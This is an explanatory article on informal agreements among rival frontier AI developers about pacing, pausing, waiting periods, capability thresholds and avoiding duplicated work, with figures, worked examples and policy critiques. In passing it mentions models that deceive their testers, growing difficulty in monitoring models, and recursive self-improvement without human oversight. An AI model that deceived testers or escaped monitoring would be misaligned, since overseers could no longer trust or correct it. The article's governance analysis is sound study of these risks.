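# Informal sequencing and non-duplication agreements between rival AI developers

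## Informal agreements, frontier developers and deployment milestones

An informal agreement between rival AI developers is an understanding that affects what each of them does but that no court or treaty body can enforce. One kind, a sequencing agreement, sets the order in which rivals take steps such as training, using or releasing a model, or names a safeguard that must come before a step. Under another kind, a non-duplication agreement, rivals divide, pool or give up work that each would otherwise do alone. The rivals are frontier developers, the companies or state programmes that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

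By early December 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were publicly calling for shared limits on AI progress, and plaintiffs were suing four of the companies over an alleged agreement to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a July 2026 petition in which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. The signatories accepted that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Each company might be happy to slow down if the others did, but none wants to go first.

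### From silent restraint to treaty

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, would both rather not start their next big training run before January. Alder could hold off and hope that Birch does the same. If Birch does, the two have something like an agreement without having discussed it, but Alder may be misreading the delay, since Birch may just be short of chips. At the other extreme, two governments could sign a treaty that forbids the run, though most of the arrangements that matter fall between these two cases.

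| Form | Who knows the terms | Who can enforce them | How a party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent mutual restraint | Nobody for certain; each side guesses from the other's conduct | Nobody; a rival can only answer in kind | It starts the run, perhaps unnoticed |
| Parallel public pledges | Everyone, as far as the wording goes | Mostly staff, customers and the press, through reputation | It announces a new policy or lets the old one lapse |
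| Private understanding | The people who were in the room | The parties themselves, by retaliating | It tells the others, or doesn't |
| Written, non-binding text | The signatories, and the public if they publish it | No court, though anyone with a copy can point to the wording | It withdraws its name or ignores the text |
| Contract | The parties, and a judge if they fall out | A court, by damages or an order | It gives notice as the contract allows, or pays for the breach |
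| Statute | Everyone | The state, even against companies that never agreed | It moves abroad or gets the law changed |
| Treaty | The member states, and usually the public | Other states, sometimes through a treaty body | The state withdraws, usually after a notice period |

The rows run from least to most formal, not from secret to open. Public pledges sit above the private understanding in the table because companies can make them without promising each other anything. Alder and Birch can each announce their plans publicly and remain free to change them. A conditional pledge ("we will wait if Birch waits") is closer to an offer. In a private understanding, the two companies have exchanged promises, which worries competition lawyers because an agreement can exist without a signed document.

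Written terms help prevent honest misunderstandings, such as whether "start" means the first test run or the full one, but they do nothing to stop a party that understands the terms from breaking them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary text from 2026, is a written agreement of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), credits the accord with promoting steps like his company's use of embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a company with access like an employee's.

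The largest change comes with the contract, because an outside party can then decide who is in the right. Before that point, Alder and Birch each judge for themselves whether the other has cheated. A contract still needs both signatures, and a court won't enforce one that breaks competition law. A statute needs neither company's signature and also covers a third company that would have refused to sign. A treaty is in one respect closer to an informal agreement, since there is no police force over states. For the companies inside each country, it is only as strong as the domestic law that carries it out.

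### The stages of a model's life

An agreement about timing needs dates to attach to, and a frontier model offers several.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer has the model predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing and code, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. Much of the next stage, post-training, is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a scorer grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well.

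The start of pretraining would have been the natural milestone for a sequencing agreement a few years ago, but much of the work has since moved to post-training. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026, while post-training's share rose from about 5% to 55%. If the estimate is roughly right, Alder could keep the exact terms of its promise to Birch and still spend the autumn improving the model it already has.

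The next milestone is internal deployment, when the company's own staff start to use the model, often before the public knows that it exists. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios. A model in internal use can therefore speed up work on its successor. Anthropic has since adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier-advancing model for research on the capabilities of later models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). This makes a model's first use in AI research a separate milestone within internal deployment.

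In a limited release, selected outside customers or testers get access to a model. In a general release, anyone can use it, either as a service the developer runs or as open weights that people can download and run on their own machines. The difference between a service and open weights matters for any agreement about release dates, because a developer can shut down a service it launched too early but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

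Outsiders can reliably see only the general release. They usually learn of a limited release too, because the company announces it or somebody with access talks. Internal deployment is mostly invisible until the company chooses to disclose its date. For example, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports, citing the system card (the technical document that a developer publishes about a model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that the company's employees had access from 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. The earlier date is uncertain, since scaling01, a pseudonymous analyst, cautions that the February version may not have been the one that the system card describes. Developers keep training a model after people start using it, so an agreement that relies on "the date of first internal use" has to define that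 date.

The start of training is even harder to observe. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, and the public knows this because Amodei disclosed it on 30 November. If he had said nothing, rivals would have had little evidence that Anthropic was holding back rather than operating as usual.

### Who the developers are, and how far apart

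The field in the United States is small enough that the heads of the three main companies could meet in person. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models.

China has no comparably small group of leading developers. Gul lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, then Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and several more, and companies from other industries keep joining them. Xiaomi, which makes phones and household goods, released its first models in 2025. Meituan, a food delivery company, joined in June 2026 with a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. An informal agreement among today's leading Chinese developers could therefore leave out next year's. These firms compete as hard with one another as with American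 firms. They also have far fewer resources. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power.

Amodei wrote in his November essay that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as quoted by Lotz. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile write-up of the essay, he put the US lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months.

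The American figure fits the rankings on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model on the index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model has stayed there for about seven weeks. These figures track models, so they don't measure the gap between companies, and a company can displace its own model. Still, Anthropic's delay was about as long as a typical model's time in first place.

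The evidence on China is better but messier. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Amodei gave a usual maximum and Epoch an average, so the two estimates are compatible, though Epoch's widest gap slightly exceeds his range.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, used a different method and reached an estimate close to Epoch's average. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, using a formula in which a model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Fitting that formula to many models and tasks at once gives each model a single capability score. V4 scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. On the same scale,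 GPT-5.5, the strongest US model in the comparison, had roughly twelve times V4's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek's own published results implied a lag of only about two months. CAISI is not a neutral party, but its figure is more believable than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that were not public.

The gap has probably narrowed since. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index by scaling01's estimate, and Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models from any country four months behind closed ones on average since January. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the difference had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year. But a percentage is a poor guide to the lag in time, because when the leader nears a test's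 maximum score, the follower can close the gap in scores without being fewer months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months.

"Five months behind" normally means that five months ago the leader could do what the follower can do now. The follower may need longer than that to reach the leader's present level. scaling01's trend lines project that Chinese models will match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its announcement. Estimates of the gap can also miss internal deployment. Epoch dates models by public release, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their best models internally for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The article adds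 about two months to correct for this, which is its author's personal estimate. With that correction, six to twelve months seems a fair description of the usual gap.

The size of the gap matters because American executives treat it as the limit on how much they can slow down. Qian quotes Amodei's September essay as saying that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Qian also asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. ChinaTalk disputes the calculation because Chinese developers learn from American models, partly by training on their outputs. It estimates that without that help they would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven. On this view, an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers, so it would reduce the lead by less than it seems to. The estimate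 rests on computing power and a few experiments, so the direction of the effect is more convincing than its size.

### Sequencing, non-duplication, pacing, pauses and standards

Public debate conflates several kinds of arrangement. In July, for instance, Axios wrote of momentum for "an AI pause or pacing mechanism", as if the two were interchangeable, but a company would have to do quite different things under each.

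If Alder and Birch agree that neither will let its staff use a new model until an outside team has tested it, they have made a sequencing agreement. The agreement sets the order of testing and internal use, but doesn't limit how large a model either company can build before testing, or how fast.

If they agree instead that neither will more than double its training compute in any one year, they are pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. If both halt every large run on 1 March and restart once three named tests exist, that is a coordinated pause, with shared conditions for starting and ending. Amodei insists on this difference, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" while still arguing for slowing it down. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, also notes that pacing in Amodei's sense does not mean halting training.

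An agreement to withhold finished models from the public for six months is also a sequencing agreement. ChinaTalk points out that it isn't pacing, though it can look like it from outside, because the companies keep building in the meantime. A waiting period before a new model may work on its successor is harder to classify. It is sequencing in form, but it is also pacing if the wait is long enough.

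Under a common safety standard, Alder and Birch both promise to protect their model weights with the same security measures, whatever stage a model has reached. They don't agree to any date or speed. Meeting the standard may delay each company by a few weeks, but a company that can meet it quickly doesn't have to slow down for its rival.

Unlike sequencing agreements, non-duplication agreements don't commit either developer to wait. If Alder builds the tests for misuse in biology, Birch builds the tests for hacking, and each uses the other's, both companies free up researchers. Unless they also agree on what those researchers do next, the arrangement could just as well speed both companies up.

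## Agreements on the order of steps

Alder and Birch can order their steps in four ways. They can take turns, so that Alder releases its model in March and Birch waits until May. They can make a step conditional, so that neither releases a model until it has passed a test for misuse in biology. They can match each other, with Alder holding off its training run for as long as Birch does. Or they can leave a waiting period between two steps, such as 30 days between finishing a model and letting staff use it for research.

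Each form of agreement needs five terms: the step it controls (the milestone), the event that brings the restriction into force (the trigger), how long the restriction lasts, what ends it, and who decides whether the trigger has occurred or the restriction has ended.

| Form | Milestone | Trigger | Length | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking | General release | Alder releases its model | Two months | Birch's turn arrives | Hardly anyone needs to, since a release is public |
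| Condition before a step | General release | A company finishes a model | As long as it takes | The model passes the test | Whoever runs the test |
| Matched steps | Start of a training run | Both companies confirm that they have stopped | As long as both hold | Either company restarts | Each company judges the other |
| Waiting period | First use in AI research | A company finishes a model | 30 days | The calendar | Whoever dates the end of training |

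A fixed waiting period takes little judgement to run, but it ends whether or not anybody has made the model safe. If the delay instead lasts until the model meets a safety condition, the parties must agree on what counts as meeting it, and neither can tell its investors how long the delay will last.

Turn-taking is the simplest form to check, but neither the best-known academic design nor the 2026 proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI use it, probably because one developer has to go second. The median top model on Epoch's index stays on top for about seven weeks, so a developer that waits two months for its turn may well release a model that is already behind.

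### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, combined a condition with matched steps. Their scheme has five stages:

1. Developers or outside auditors test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models.
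3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the failed model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work restarts once the developers reach a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting it above the threshold for stopping, so that a model might have to pass a harder and more varied set of tests than the set it failed.

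Besides pausing training, developers would restrict similar models that customers already use, which they can't do once the weights are open. They would also hold back related research papers so that nobody else could quickly rebuild the capability. Alaga and Schuett were less sure about stopping the research itself.

Unlike a general moratorium, the pause begins after a failed test. It has no fixed length. Who decides depends on which of four versions of the scheme the developers adopt.

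| Version | Who tests | Who tells the rivals | Who checks that they stop | Who lets them restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | The developer, by publishing its results | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement, by contract | An outside auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, backed by contractual penalties | The developers together |
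| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all of them | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Pausing required by law | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Only voluntary pausing is fully informal, and Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the other versions. They expect that, without a commitment, the other developers would want to restart before the company whose model failed does. A contract is firmer, though a developer can still choose to pay the penalty and keep training. They think the mutual auditor comes close to the best balance between what would help and what companies might accept, but their eventual aim is a legal requirement.

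The paper sets no danger threshold and no measure of when two models are "similar", so Birch wouldn't know whether a failure at Alder obliged it to stop. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they find "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but that phrase doesn't specify how dangerous the capabilities must be.

The trigger also gives developers reasons to cheat. A leading developer could falsely report a failure to halt its rivals, and where several auditors apply different tests, a developer that is behind might want a pause to catch up. Both are reasons to give the decision to an outsider. A pause could also end in a sudden leap in capability if developers may still work on small models, because they can accumulate better training methods and apply them all at once when large training runs restart. Alaga and Schuett conclude that a pause has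 to slow capability research as well as deployment.

They acknowledged having no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits. They also doubted that a pause would let China catch up, partly because they thought Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models. That reassurance is less convincing now that a dozen or so Chinese companies build large models in competition with one another.

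### Anthropic's pledge and the two waits

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, contains a conditional pledge of matched steps. The company wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if rivals near the frontier verifiably held back too and systems existed to check them. An article in Lawfare, a law and security publication, took this as a market leader saying it was prepared to halt its most lucrative products if its competitors did the same. That reading is slightly generous, because by writing "we expect" the company forecasts its own conduct and leaves itself room to decide otherwise.

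The pledge is incomplete by Anthropic's own standard. The same essay says that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but it specifies none of these. It also doesn't define which developers count as near the frontier. Moonshot was about five months behind in July, and if that is near enough, Moonshot can release Anthropic from its pledge by not pausing.

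Suppose every developer pledged to stop if all the others did. They could all keep training at full speed without breaking the pledge. For a pause to happen, someone has to set a date for everyone to stop, or stop first and see who follows. Anthropic judged that one company could pause alone immediately, but that this would accomplish much less, mainly changing which company was in front.

In November Anthropic went first with a much smaller step, a 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research. Work on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend), security and safety is exempt, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei calls the wait an experiment and that Anthropic may lengthen it over time.

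The 14-day wait is modest but unusually well defined. It delays a new model's first use in capability research, starting when training ends on a model that advances the frontier and ending after 14 days. Its weakness is that Anthropic itself judges whether a model advances the frontier. Nothing in the rule depends on what any rival does.

Amodei wants a law to impose a longer wait on every frontier developer, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. The wait would be "set at perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified government agency could increase it substantially. During that time, no company could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later ones. The purpose is to stop short of full recursive self-improvement,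 in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding, while allowing the ordinary uses of AI in AI development that companies have relied on for years.

A wait required by law differs from Anthropic's voluntary one in length. It also differs in who decides, since Alder could no longer shorten it after a bad quarter.

### OpenAI's thresholds and the perplexity measure

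On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei's essay came out, OpenAI published a proposal setting conditions for developers to meet before taking further steps. Its first principle is that developers should accept limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, though these limits can move as safety methods and human abilities improve. Its second is that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI favors measuring capability with perplexity, alongside other evaluations.

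Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The developer takes text that the model never saw in training and splits it into tokens, which are short fragments such as a word or part of one. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N),

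and perplexity is e raised to that number. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens every time. Lower is better.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for the measure the week before in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published with the company's scores. On text from OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below 0.8, and at about 0.76 a model began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. With natural logarithms, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 lowers perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1, so small differences in the score matter a great deal.

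Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know which ones. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it. His example of such an achievement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI likewise wants the criteria for crossing the first limit to focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

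Amodei's wait slows the loop in which each model helps to build the next, however capable the models are. OpenAI's threshold limits how capable the resulting models can be, and would apply equally if human researchers had done all the work.

OpenAI's proposal is less specific than the 14-day wait. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it doesn't give the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify the consequences for a developer that broke the rules. If the first limit is meant to come before the capabilities that Pachocki expects, it would presumably have to stop developers at 0.70 or earlier.

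Perplexity also misses much of the progress made after pretraining, as Pachocki acknowledges. Learning to reason step by step in post-training can make a model drastically more capable without changing its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they were released almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period. Mowshowitz still considers the measure useful because pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

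Even within pretraining, equal steps on the scale may not represent equal gains. Some of any text is unpredictable, so no model can reduce its error below a certain floor, and nobody knows where that floor is. If it is 0.60, a model that moves from 0.76 to 0.68 has eliminated half of its avoidable error. If it is 0.30, the same move eliminates only about a sixth. Developers choosing a series of thresholds would therefore not know how far apart the thresholds were in terms of real improvement.

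### What a wait is worth

Anthropic says that the length of task AI models can reliably complete, measured by how long the work would take a skilled person, has been doubling roughly every four months (about 122 days). If that pace holds, this length grows by a factor of 2^(d/122) over a wait of d days. The factor is about 1.08 for 14 days, 1.4 for 60 days, and 1.7 for 90 days. If a developer whose best model can handle 12-hour tasks had not waited 60 to 90 days, its best model would instead handle tasks of about 17 to 20 hours.

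During a 90-day wait, Alder's researchers carry on with the previous model, new chips arrive, and training runs that don't need the new model continue. The figures above don't account for this, because they are calculated as if the wait delayed everything.

Suppose researchers work s times as fast with the new model as with its predecessor. If they wait w days to use it, the work they do in that time would have taken only w/s days with the new model, so they lose w(1 − 1/s) days. With a 90-day wait, they lose 15 days if the new model makes research 20% faster and 45 days if it makes research twice as fast.

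There is some evidence on how large s could be. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic. According to Tech Trenches, it found that progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as before (with estimates from 1.3 to 3 times), and that the company's own use of AI probably accounted for around 80% of the gain. This roughly implies that AI made progress about 1.8 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. If a wait took away all of that help, 60 to 90 days of waiting would set a developer back 27 to 40 days, and the factor would fall from 1.4–1.7 to about 1.2–1.3. A real wait takes away only the newest model, so a single wait should cause a smaller delay.

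The progress lost to waiting adds up over several generations of models, and the loss grows as AI does more of the research. In Lifland's simulation, a 60-to-90-day wait delays the arrival of an AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and of one that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout, delays the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians of very wide distributions. In the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining has an effect of only two or three days, an estimate that Lifland suspects is slightly too low.

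In his figures for the longer wait, Lifland assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement to a model, an assumption he calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a developer that improved its models in many small steps could avoid much of the delay.

Even the generous figures look small compared with what people hope to gain from slowing down. In his September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it would take many years. A 60-to-90-day wait would provide a few months of that time, so Lifland supports it but wants it to be longer.

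### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose Alder builds a model, uses it for a year to design its successors, and never releases it. This would not break an agreement that controls only releases. The 14-day wait would cover the model because the wait starts when training ends. Coordinated pausing would also cover it, because a failed test stops development as well as deployment. A perplexity threshold would work too, since a developer can score an unreleased model, and OpenAI's published scores already include an internal one. The agreement just has to apply at training or first use.

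An upgrade under an old name is harder to deal with. Birch can retrain a model, keep its name and say that no new model exists. Something like this has happened even without an agreement to evade. Alaga and Schuett note that the version of GPT-4 that outsiders examined differed from the one OpenAI released. They suggest that the company supplying the computing power could check a hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if the weights change. But the hash would change after a trivial fix as well as after a major upgrade, so it would show only that Birch had changed something.

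The agreement therefore needs to specify how much better a model must be to count as new, and which earlier model it is compared with. Say a model counts as new if it can handle tasks 10% longer than the previous version. If task length doubles every four months, it grows by about 8% in two weeks. Birch could upgrade its model every two weeks, stay under the threshold each time, and never wait. To prevent this, the parties would have to compare each version with the last one that went through a wait.

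Research that serves both safety and capability has no such simple fix. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the kind they prefer, makes models both better behaved and more useful. Routine engineering is just as hard to classify. Anthropic describes an incident in which an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the faulty setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would have taken an engineer two or three days. If a model did this during its 14-day wait, it is unclear whether that would count as capability research, because the model would only be repairing a computer system, but the repair would allow capability research to resume.

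For now, the company draws this line itself. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge it, but that his essay doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or record which jobs used the new model. Alaga and Schuett would limit the computing power and data available for safety work during a pause, as well as the capability gains it may produce. A stricter rule would keep the results of all exempt work out of the next model until the wait had ended. That would be easier to apply than a test of what researchers intended, but it would delay some real safety improvements.

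Two companies can't directly compare perplexity scores if their software splits text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose Alder's and Birch's models predict the same document equally well overall, but Alder's software splits it into 1,000 tokens and Birch's into 800. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so if Birch's is 1.00, Alder's is 0.80, and Alder appears far ahead. Averaging per character instead would remove this distortion.

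Differences in training data would still affect the scores, because a model trained on more code will predict code better. OpenAI measured its published scores on its own private code. If it shared that code so that others could run the test, the code might end up in their training data and spoil the test. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief says that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. Outsiders can't look for a way to convert between them because other labs' figures aren't available, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki thinks that transferable comparisons are possible if companies become more open.

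An outside body could hold a secret collection of text and score every model on it. Alternatively, each company could promise not to exceed its current score by more than a set amount. This would not require comparing companies, but it would tend to keep them in their current order, so a company in fourth place would have little reason to sign.

### Promises with an exit

Alder has given up little if it alone decides when its promise ends. Tech Trenches makes this complaint about both Anthropic's June pledge and its delay to pretraining. It called the pledge one "that never has to be kept, because one of them never will", meaning that some rival would always refuse to slow down. By November Anthropic no longer made its restraint depend on rivals, but the delay lasts until the company is satisfied with its own progress on safety. The objection applies less to the 14-day wait, which has a fixed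 length, though the company can still end the experiment whenever it likes.

The reply is that a small step can spread, an effect Amodei calls a "Race to the Top." When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after hearing about it from a few candidates. He reports a similar effect with customers and the press. His evidence is his own experience, and he has an obvious stake in the theory, since it justifies building frontier models at Anthropic. He also concedes that a company that stays ahead gains more influence over others but speeds up the whole field.

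Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting story but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. That would mislead rivals about how much the practice matters. His larger objection is that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to build superintelligence as well as a race to behave well, and that even the best current behavior is "woefully inadequate".

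Whether other companies can adopt a step also depends on how well its author has defined it. Birch could adopt a 14-day wait tomorrow, and its staff would know what the rule required, apart from the disputed line around safety work, but it could not copy a promise to wait until Anthropic is satisfied. Lifland also thinks a company that has already run a two-week wait should find it easier to run a longer one. The Indian Express reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that he agreed with Amodei on the need to pace the frontier. But the plan OpenAI published in November proposed a threshold without a number, which is a different kind of step from the wait Anthropic announced the same day.

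## Agreements not to duplicate work

Alder and Birch can avoid repeating each other's work in four ways. If Birch is ahead, Alder can drop its own project and help Birch finish. They can divide a field, with Alder building the biology tests and Birch the hacking tests. They can pool their staff and chips in one project. Or they can work separately and share results, so that neither has to repeat an experiment the other has run.

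Giving way requires the greatest sacrifice, because a company that stops competing loses staff and customers it may never win back. Dividing a field leaves each company dependent on the other for half of it. Companies that pool their work first have to agree on who will own and control the result. Sharing requires the least sacrifice, though Birch has to trust Alder that a shared result is right unless Birch repeats some of the work.

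Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists similar options for safety work, including joint testing, pooled computing power and jointly built models for evaluations. He says companies might exchange safety methods partly to avoid redundant work. He also lists market allocation, in which rivals divide a market, among the antitrust concerns.

### What a second attempt is worth

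Suppose Alder and Birch are each looking for a way to catch models that deceive their testers, and each has a 50% chance of finding one. If the attempts are independent, both fail 25% of the time, so at least one succeeds 75% of the time. Merging them into a single attempt with a 50% chance saves the cost of the second but lowers the chance of success by 25 percentage points. The merged team would need a 75% chance to do as well as the two separate teams. Extra people and chips might achieve that if the separate teams were short of them, but they won't help much if the merged team is pursuing a bad idea.

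The same reasoning applies to checking. Say each company's test misses a dangerous flaw 20% of the time. If both companies test the same model independently, the flaw gets past both tests only 4% of the time. If they divide the checks so that only one company tests for each flaw, a dangerous flaw gets through 20% of the time, five times as often.

Real attempts are rarely independent, since AI researchers read the same papers and move between the same companies. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts, where 0 means the attempts are independent and 1 means they always succeed or fail together. If each attempt fails with probability q, both fail with probability q² + ρq(1 − q).

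| Correlation (ρ) | At least one of two attempts succeeds | Both checks miss the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 68.75% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 20% |

If the companies' results have a correlation of 0.5, merging two attempts into one lowers the chance of success by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 25 if the results are independent. A second check then lowers the miss rate only from 20% to 12%. Companies that use similar methods therefore lose less by dividing the work. They could also catch more with a second check by designing it differently from the first.

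We have assumed so far that success is good, but in capability work it may not be. If Alder and Birch are each trying to build a system that nobody yet knows how to control, the second attempt raises the chance that somebody builds it from 50% to 75%. If each project also carries a 10% risk of a serious accident, two independent projects carry a 19% risk of at least one accident. A merger would reduce these risks only if the companies didn't use the money and chips they saved to go faster.

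Companies also have more reason to share safety results than capability results. If Birch copies Alder's method for catching deceptive models, Alder's own models are no less safe, but if Birch copies a better way of training, Alder loses part of its lead. The public usually has more reason to want safety results shared, too, though many methods serve both safety and capability.

Economists have mostly studied duplication through patent races, where the first firm to invent something wins the prize. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, showed that such races can attract too much research, because each firm ignores how far its own effort reduces its rivals' chances. Suppose two companies each have an independent 50% chance of producing an invention worth V, and they split the prize if both succeed. The second company to enter can expect 0.375V, because it has a 25% chance of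 winning the whole prize and a 25% chance of winning half. Society gains only 0.25V from the second attempt, because a second copy of the invention adds nothing. If an attempt costs 0.3V, the second company still enters, and society is 0.05V worse off.

That calculation assumes that the inventor captures all of the invention's value, but much of it usually goes to customers and to rivals who learn from it. Jones and Williams (1998), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, allowed for duplication and still estimated that the best level of research spending in the United States was at least two to four times the actual level. So duplication doesn't by itself mean that there is too much research. Nelson's 1961 work on parallel development supports running several approaches at once while each is cheap and nobody knows which will work, then dropping most of them before the expensive stage. By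 that reasoning, having rival teams work on early safety ideas is well worth the money. Rival frontier training runs are harder to justify, especially if they also create risks for people outside the race.

### OpenAI's promise to give way

The best-known promise to give way to a leading developer is in the OpenAI Charter, which dates from April 2018 (Willison, 2026). OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements", but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

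OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later presented the clause as a way to avoid racing in the last stage of development. Duplicated capability work would also be most expensive, and possibly most dangerous, at that stage.

The Charter doesn't name a judge, so OpenAI would presumably decide for itself whether a rival qualified. It would have to forecast the success of work that the rival keeps largely secret, and also decide whether the rival was "value-aligned", which few companies are in a position to do fairly. Even an honest judge could be unable to apply the clause if two developers were evenly matched, which is a realistic problem because the top model changes so often. Suppose Alder and Birch both adopt the clause, and each has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. The clause doesn't specify which should help the other.

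The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, with the clause intact. But *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which set out the company's operating principles that April, did not repeat the promise, as Euronews (2026) pointed out. Altman did write that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is closer to a coordinated pause than to giving way, since OpenAI would continue its own project afterwards.

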